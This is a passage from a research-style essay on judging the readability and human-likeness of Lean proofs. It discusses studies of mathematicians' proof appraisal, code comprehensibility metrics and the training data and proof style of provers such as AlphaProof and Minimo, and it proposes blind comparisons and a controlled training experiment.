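| natural | 0.00 | −0.31 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| explanatory | 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| minimal | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.28 | −0.12 |

"Natural" doesn't belong clearly to any one of the four dimensions. Mathematicians tended to use it for proofs that they also found fairly useful, fairly precise and not very intricate. Its loadings are almost the same as those of "explanatory", which suggests that a natural proof, in this sense, is one that helps people see why the theorem holds. "Minimal" has only weak loadings, so brevity seems to be a poor guide to any of the dimensions. The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

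The mathematicians had informal proofs in mind, and the word may mean something else to people who write Lean. Each also chose a different proof, so the study is about how the words relate to each other and can't show whether two mathematicians would describe the same proof in the same way.

### Disagreement about one proof

In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) showed 112 mathematicians a proof that if finitely many points in the plane are not all on one line, then some line contains exactly two of them. The proof pairs each line through at least two of the points with each point not on that line, and picks the pair with the smallest distance between point and line. If the chosen line contained three of the points, two of them would lie on the same side of the spot nearest to the chosen point. The inner one of those two would then be even closer to the line joining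 the outer one to the chosen point, which contradicts the choice of the smallest distance.

This proof appears in *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a well-known collection of especially beautiful proofs, whose editors call it "simply the best". Yet 60.4% of the mathematicians rated it below the midpoint for aesthetics, and only 31.5% rated it above. Opinions on the other three dimensions were also widely spread. The raters fell into three rough groups:

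- 51 found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and not intricate;
- 25 found it useful, but low on the other three dimensions;
- 36 gave it low scores on everything, especially aesthetics.

One mathematician's rating was a poor guide to another's, and neither career stage nor the difference between pure and applied mathematics predicted the ratings. Each person gave related adjectives, such as "ingenious" and "inspired", ratings that were consistent with each other, so the questionnaire was reliable in that sense and carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement.

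*Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) suggests that some of this disagreement comes from people using the rating scale differently. If one person gives two proofs 8 and 6 and another gives them 5 and 3, they disagree about both scores but agree about which proof is better. A study of a single proof can't detect this agreement. Sa and colleagues therefore asked 31 mathematicians to compare pairs of proofs from a set of eight and choose the more beautiful proof in each pair. Each person judged eight pairs, and a statistical model combined the choices into one score per proof.

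One study measured agreement among mathematicians by splitting them at random into two halves, scoring the proofs separately from each half's choices, and correlating the two sets of scores. The average correlation over many random splits was 0.64. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ranked highest. When participants judged equations instead of proofs, the correlation was about 0.7 within each of three groups (British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates), and the groups largely agreed with each other.

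Mathematicians therefore share some taste, but the 0.64 correlation is between the average ratings of two groups of about fifteen people. Averaging cancels many personal quirks, so two individual mathematicians could still disagree often. The proofs were also of different theorems, and some raters may have favored Euclid's proof partly because they liked the theorem. Two Lean proofs of the same theorem would probably be harder to rank.

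Sa and colleagues also describe a later experiment by Inglis and Aberdein that supports hiding a proof's source. Inglis and Aberdein showed the same proof to 203 mathematicians and told half of them that it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians who were told this rated the proof more highly than those who weren't, while applied mathematicians showed no such effect. Labeling a proof "AI-generated" could plausibly affect its ratings too, by lowering them.

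### Readers who don't know Lean

All of these proofs were in ordinary mathematical language, which every rater could read. Many mathematicians and most students can't read Lean. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, studied students in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. Their system translates a student's written proof into Lean, checks each step, and translates the result back into ordinary language, so students don't need to see any Lean. None of the 23 students could have written a Lean proof on their own.

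In interviews at the end, the researchers gave each student a five-minute introduction to Lean's syntax and asked them to read the Lean version of one of their own steps. Twenty of the 23 said it was useful to know the code existed, but that reading it gave them no further information they needed. One found the language daunting and could mostly read only the comments.

The other three did learn something, in each case from the comments. One discovered that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind. Another found that the system had used the conclusion to prove one of the steps, which made the argument circular.

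This was an imperfect test of readability because the interface had already explained the steps in ordinary language, leaving the code little to add. The code was also written by a language model, though a student might have learned no more from a well-written human version. But the students knew the mathematics and had written the step themselves, which should have made the code about as easy to follow as Lean can be for a beginner. A Lean expert could presumably have read the same lines without trouble, so a readability score for a Lean proof means little unless it specifies the reader.

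Expert judges found that only 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps properly explained what was wrong, mainly because the error Lean reported often concerned a much smaller step than the one the student had written. Hints about what to do next were clearer (11 of 13), because they came from lemmas that the researchers had matched to the course's marking scheme.

### Automatic readability scores for software

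Programmers have tried for much longer than mathematicians to predict from a text alone whether people will understand it. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested 121 metrics on Java code in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. Most measured properties of the code itself, such as its length, nesting depth and the length of its names. Others measured its documentation or the reader's experience. The researchers showed 63 developers up to eight pieces of code and asked whether they understood each one. Developers who said yes then had to answer three questions about it.

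None of the 121 metrics correlated significantly with either claimed or actual understanding. Scalabrino and colleagues illustrate how a metric can fail with four short lines of code that fetch a website's cookies. The code looks readable because it is concise and has sensible names, but a developer who has never used the functions it calls may not know what happens if there are no cookies. The Lean proof that Mathlib's review guide recommends combines three library lemmas and has the same problem for someone who doesn't know them.

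Scalabrino and colleagues found that models combining metrics were slightly better than single metrics at predicting which code people understood, but not good enough for practical use. They also report that another team combined metrics in a reanalysis of an earlier version of their data and could partly predict which code people understood.

*Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) turns to comparisons, much as Sa and colleagues did, and its results are more encouraging. De Silva and colleagues trained models on the same data and on 12,100 readability ratings from an older study. Some models predicted people's answers about one piece of code, and others predicted which of two pieces people would find easier. They compared each model with a crude baseline, such as always giving the most common answer. The single-piece models beat their baselines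 by at most 33.4% on average and often did worse. The comparison models beat theirs by up to 137.8%, or 74.7% when predicting a particular developer's answers.

These percentages depend on how weak the baselines were, so they don't mean that the second kind of model is usually right. Most of the data is students' opinions about how readable the code was, and nobody checked whether they understood it.

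The scores for Lean proofs in earlier sections, such as the automation rate and the number of intermediate claims, are the same kind of measurement as Scalabrino's metrics. They might work better for proofs than for Java, but this needs to be tested on readers. If comparisons are more reliable than ratings, Nikolaou's planned survey might also do better to ask which of two pairs of proofs is more alike, rather than for a rating from 1 to 7.

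### A blind comparison of Lean proofs

None of the Lean studies described so far reports a test in which several mathematicians compared human and machine proofs of the same theorems without knowing which was which. Fu and colleagues' human check of Proof-Refactor compared two machine rewrites. The research above suggests how to design a blind test that compares human and machine proofs.

The two proofs in each pair should establish the same Lean statement with the same version of Mathlib. Researchers could use unreviewed first drafts of recent Mathlib contributions as the human proofs. The theorems should be newer than the prover's training data, and the contributors would have to confirm that they wrote the drafts without AI.

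Even with the authors' names hidden, numbered hypotheses such as `h₄` and `h₅` could identify a prover, just as "we are done" identified the program in 2013. Researchers could format both proofs the same way and rename the hypotheses by a fixed rule. But names and comments also help readers, so some raters should see the proofs unaltered. At the end, all raters should guess which proof came from the machine. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

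The raters should include regular Lean users and mathematicians who have only learned to read Lean, with separate results for each group. For each pair of proofs, they would say which better explains why the theorem is true. They should also answer a few questions about the argument, such as where it uses a particular hypothesis, because people can misjudge whether they have understood it.

Researchers would then need to measure how far the raters agree. Suppose five raters compare the human and machine proofs of four theorems:

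| Theorem | Votes for the human proof | Votes for the machine proof | Pairs of raters who agree (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Two raters agree with probability A = 26/40 = 0.65. The human proofs got 12 of the 20 votes, so chance alone would give agreement of C = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A standard statistic, Fleiss' kappa, corrects for this:

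κ = (A − C) / (1 − C) = 0.13 / 0.48 = 0.27.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at the level of chance, so these raters agree only modestly.

Now suppose that every theorem had split three votes to two in favour of the human proof. The human proofs would again have 12 of the 20 votes, but A would fall to 0.4 and κ to −0.25. A report that mathematicians preferred the human proofs 60% of the time would fit both cases. In the first, the raters mostly agree about which proof of each theorem is better, and the machine wins two of the four. In the second, they agree on nothing. (Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the votes go the same way. If the human proofs won 19 of the 20 votes, κ would be slightly negative despite near-unanimity, so the researchers should publish the votes as well.)

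A blind comparison needs many theorems to detect a modest preference. Suppose that for 60% of all theorems, most raters prefer the human proof. Researchers would need about 200 theorems to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the 5% significance level. If five people each spend twenty minutes on every pair of proofs, that takes more than 330 hours of mathematicians' time, which is presumably one reason to use language-model judges.

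## Provers whose training data are known

A blind comparison could show that a prover's proofs look human, but not where the resemblance came from. To find that out, researchers need to know what the prover was trained on, which developers have described in detail for a few systems.

### What AlphaProof learned from

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO. Its neural network reads the current goal, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program then tries the suggestions in Lean. Training had three stages:

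| Stage | Material | Human proofs in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text | none, because the developers removed all Lean code |
| Fine-tuning | about 300,000 tactic steps from Mathlib | all of it |
| Reinforcement learning | AlphaProof's own successful proofs, mixed with the Mathlib steps | 10% of each batch |

People also supplied the problems for reinforcement learning, but almost entirely in ordinary language and without Lean proofs. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million of these problems into 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, so even a mistranslated problem was useful.

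AlphaProof's reinforcement learning ran for a million training steps with 4,096 examples in each. Mathlib supplied 10% of these, so the network trained on about 410 million Mathlib examples, or roughly 1,400 repetitions of every human step in the collection. If style simply followed the human material, AlphaProof's proofs should look a lot like Mathlib's.

### Short proofs that are hard to read

They don't. One of the sample proofs that Hubert and colleagues published is for a 2020 IMO problem. Given a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, the task is to show that

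(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. The first sets up the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d², and people usually start this way too. The second is an `nlinarith` call with five hints: the inequality from the first tactic, and the lemma `pow_three` applied to each of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a.

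That lemma states that x³ = x · (x · x), which seems unrelated to this proof. `nlinarith` uses any square in its input, so the first of these hints probably works because it contains (a − b) · (a − b). A person would write `sq_nonneg (a - b)`. Squares of differences are common in proofs of inequalities, but they are easy to miss in this one.

The reward probably explains why the proof is compressed. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, and a small proof inside a tactic adds no penalty. The first tactic contains five such proofs, all `by linarith`, but they establish only three facts, that a, b and c are nonnegative. Stating each fact once with `have` would be clearer, but the proof would then lose five points instead of two.

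When several suggested tactics lead to the same position, AlphaProof's search keeps the one with the best combination of short text and short running time, which may be why its proofs often leave out spaces. This doesn't explain the unnecessary brackets in `(by((bound)))`, or why AlphaProof often names a variable `and`. The network trains on its own successful proofs, so it may have repeated harmless quirks from earlier proofs until they became common.

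Provers rewarded only for correctness tend to generate long proofs, so the contrast with AlphaProof suggests that the reward has a large effect on style. But AlphaProof also generates proofs one tactic at a time, while many of the others generate whole proofs at once, and this difference could affect style too.

### What mathematicians made of the proofs

Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave full marks to each of AlphaProof's three IMO solutions. In a post in *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International*, a 2024 online discussion, Gowers noted that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, but that "the essential mathematics was done by the program". Neither the marks nor his comment addresses the readability of the proofs.

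Myers did comment on readability a year later, when Harmonic released Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 problems. Another user of Lean's public chat had complained that these were far longer than AlphaProof's and full of `have`. Myers replied that `have` statements may be a reasonable way to structure a proof, although Mathlib's style would favour many short lemmas. He found the long proofs "a lot more readable than AlphaProof's solutions last year". This is another case in which the shorter proofs were harder to read, though the comparison isn't controlled because the problems were different.

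Anyone scoring the 2024 proofs should also check which version they have. DeepMind first released them with explanatory comments. Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team confirmed at the time that Lean experts had added these comments. The team removed them from the published paper so that each proof would fit on a page (Wieser, 2025, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*).

Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blogger's close reading of the solutions, separates the ugliness of the code from the quality of the argument. Problem 2 is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is eventually constant as n grows. The only answer is a = b = 1. The main idea is to work with remainders on division by ab + 1. For a = 2 and b = 3 this number is 7, which divides both 2⁵ + 3 = 35 and 3⁵ + 2 = 245, but doesn't divide 2⁶ + 3 = 67. Both cases recur for arbitrarily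 large n, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

AlphaProof used this idea, and Lemmata found that its argument more or less matched the nicest of the official solutions. The one conceptual oddity was that AlphaProof proved what would follow if ab + 1 divided the eventual common divisor before proving that it does.

Problem 6 concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. People usually begin by proving general facts about such a function, for example that it never takes the same value twice. As far as Lemmata could tell, AlphaProof proved no general facts and worked through a very long list of cases, unlike any human solution that Lemmata had seen. AlphaProof therefore produced, with the same training, one argument that people would recognise and another that they wouldn't, and the code for both was hard to read.

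### A human idea in very strange Lean

The clearest example of a familiar argument in unfamiliar code is AlphaProof's proof of a 2016 Putnam problem. A function f satisfies

f(x) + f(1 − 1/x) = arctan x

for every x other than 0, and the task is to find the integral of f from 0 to 1. The trick is that replacing x by 1 − 1/x three times leads back to x. For instance, 2 becomes 1/2, then −1, then 2 again. Writing the equation for all three numbers and eliminating the other two values of f gives

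2f(x) = arctan x − arctan(1 − 1/x) + arctan(1/(1 − x)).

AlphaProof solves the problem this way, as people do. Its second tactic states that the integral of f equals the integral of half the right-hand side, though it writes 1/(1 − x) as 1 − 1/(1 − 1/x) and calls the variable `R`.

A few lines later, the proof bizarrely splits into two cases, according to whether any real numbers exist, and closes the first with one tactic. The penalty for each tactic should discourage this, but when a proof branches, AlphaProof's reward counts only the longest branch. The useless case therefore lowers the reward by only one point, for the split, because the tactic that closes it isn't counted.

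A text score would rate this proof as very different from anything a person would write, yet its main idea is the usual human one. That shared idea is weak evidence that AlphaProof absorbed human reasoning, because anyone who wants to find f from this equation almost has to make the same substitution. Hubert and colleagues also acknowledge that the pretraining text may have included natural-language solutions to some old competition problems, so AlphaProof's network may have been trained on a solution to this one.

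### An early prover trained on Mathlib

In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on about 128,000 human tactic steps from Lean 3 (the version then in use) and its library. They added millions of exercises that a program had extracted from the proof terms, such as filling in a missing piece or predicting the next lemma. The extra exercises raised the share of test theorems the model proved from 32% to 48%.

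More than a third of the proofs it found were shorter than Mathlib's and produced smaller proof terms. After examining a small sample of these, Han and colleagues contributed 19 improvements to Mathlib. So even in 2021, a model trained on human proofs didn't necessarily reproduce their length. (The figure covers only theorems that the model could prove, which were probably easier than average.)

The model had certainly learned Mathlib's wording. Han and colleagues gave it the statements of about 2,800 theorems that joined the library after they had collected their data, and its first guess at the theorem's name was exactly right 20% of the time. It also proved one test theorem with a single line:

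```lean
simpa [le_antisymm_iff, norm_nonneg] using @norm_eq_zero α _ g
```

The main fact in this line, that only the zero element has norm zero, is a library lemma that a person had already stated, named and proved. The model needed some skill to find the lemma and fit it to the goal. Although the line looks like something an experienced contributor would write, it contains little reasoning that the model could have learned from people.

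Han and colleagues also observed that their models picked up stylistic biases from the training data, and suggested that reinforcement learning might amplify them. One of their tables shows why such a change is hard to measure. In Lean 3, a semicolon between two tactics runs the second on every goal that the first leaves. The extra exercises contained no tactics chained this way, yet after training on them the model's successful proofs contained 425 chained steps, up from 266. That is a 60% rise, but the model also proved 50% more theorems, so chained steps per theorem proved rose by only about 6%.

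AlphaProof would be a good system for testing the suggestion about reinforcement learning, because its developers, Hubert and colleagues, saved versions of the network during training. They used these versions to track how many problems the network solved and how much search it needed, but not the style of its proofs.

### A prover that began from axioms

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) used no human proofs in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. Their system, Minimo, starts as a language model with random parameters and is given only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It invents statements, tries to prove them and learns from the results. A filter restricts the model to well-formed statements, so even before training it produces something it can try to prove.

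Most early attempts fail, but a failed search often proves other things by accident. The program relabels these as if they had been the goal and removes the irrelevant steps. Without this relabelling, the system ended up inventing only easy statements. With it, proofs of the statements it invented grew longer over a few rounds:

| Subject | Average steps, early and late | Longest proof, early and late |
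|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 → 5.00 | 4 → 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 → 4.21 | 5 → 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 → 3.35 | 4 → 7 |

Minimo also became better at proving theorems that people had chosen. Poesia and colleagues tested it on 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. In the final round it proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 by induction on m, the usual textbook method. Induction on n gets stuck, because the axioms define addition by recursion on its second argument. A prover can therefore find the usual human proof without having seen any human proofs, because the axioms allow few alternatives.

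Most of the scores for Lean proofs can't be applied to Minimo, which works in a small proof system called Peano. Peano has no `omega` or `nlinarith`, so an automation rate would be meaningless. One step in Peano does far less than many Lean tactics, so proof lengths aren't comparable either. Minimo can't add lemmas to its library, and because every proof depends on the same few axioms, dependency closures would hardly distinguish one argument from another. Researchers could still compare Minimo's choices, such as the variable it uses for induction, with those in human proofs written in Peano.

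The lack of human influence on Minimo shows most clearly in the statements it generated to prove. Its hardest group theory statement was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity. This is true, and the proof took nine steps, but no mathematician would have reason to state it. People had posed nearly all the problems behind AlphaProof's training, so it did not need to generate its own topics.

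### An experiment that would separate the explanations

These systems differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of human proofs. A controlled experiment would train small Lean provers that are identical except for the proofs they start from.

The important step is to vary wording and argument separately. Researchers could pick several dozen families of theorems that have two well-known proofs. The irrationality of √2, √3 and √5 is one family, since the school proof by descent and the proof by counting prime factors both work for all three. Suppose that descent is the usual method in the human proofs. The four starting conditions would be:

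| Prover | Starting proofs |
|---|---|
| Human | human proofs from Mathlib and the chosen families, unchanged |
| Reworded | the same arguments, with different names, layout and equivalent tactics |
| Rerouted | the original wording, but with counting in place of descent, and similar swaps in the other families |
| No proofs | none |

All four would have the same library, practice problems, reward and computing budget. The prover without proofs would at first need a filter like Minimo's to write valid tactics. As with AlphaProof, the researchers would remove Lean code from the pretraining text. They would also train each prover with and without mathematical prose in that text, because a model could learn descent from a textbook. One more prover would start from the human proofs and lose a point for every tactic, while the others would earn rewards only for correctness.

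During reinforcement learning, the provers should train only on their own proofs, because continued training on proof steps from Mathlib could keep their style from changing. The researchers would save a copy of each prover at several stages and test every copy on the same new theorems. They should also use the same version of Lean throughout. A reader in Wieser's discussion thread found that a published AlphaProof proof no longer compiled, apparently because a tactic had changed.

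Three kinds of score would be enough. The predictability of the source text under an n-gram model, restricted to names and layout that the prover chose itself, would measure wording. The number of steps and intermediate claims, which Aryal counts in proof terms, would measure structure. For the argument, experts who don't know which prover wrote a proof would record its method, and the "route share" would be the percentage of proofs that use the usual human one. The possible explanations predict different results:

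| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The prover copies wording | The reworded prover's text differs from the human-trained prover's, but all route shares are similar |
| The library or the theorem dictates the argument | Even the prover without proofs has a high route share, which may fall if researchers remove the lemmas that favour that route |
| The prover absorbs arguments from Lean proofs | Route share is high for the human and reworded provers, and much lower for the rerouted one |
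| The prover absorbs arguments from prose | Route share is higher with prose in pretraining, whatever the starting proofs |
| The reward determines style | Differences in wording and structure shrink during reinforcement learning, and the penalty for each tactic produces fewer, denser steps |

More than one of these could be true. Suppose the route shares were 70% for the human-trained prover, 68% for the reworded one, 30% for the rerouted one and 35% for the one trained without proofs. Rewording the proofs would have lowered the share by 2 points and changing their arguments would have lowered it by 40, which would be strong evidence that the prover had learned arguments. If all four shares were near 70%, the human proofs would have made little difference to the choice of method.

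To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a route share of 60% from one of 40% at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly 100 theorems per prover. They should compare the provers on theorems that all of them can prove, and check that these aren't just the easy ones with a single obvious method. They would also need several training runs per condition, since one run might settle on a method by chance. If AlphaProof's odd habits arose from copying harmless quirks, separate runs should develop different habits.

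Three runs of each of the nine provers would make 27 runs. AlphaProof's reinforcement learning took the equivalent of about 80,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips. At a hundredth of that scale, each run would take about 800 days on one chip, and all 27 would take about 21,600, or about a quarter of what AlphaProof used.

The test theorems should include some that don't resemble the training examples. A prover that has seen descent used for √2 might reuse it for the cube root of 2 just because the statements are similar. It would be more impressive if it used descent to show that x² + y² = 3z² has no solution in positive whole numbers, which can also be proved by counting factors of 3. If the human-trained prover usually chose descent for that theorem and the rerouted one usually chose counting, they would have learned methods they could apply to new problems.
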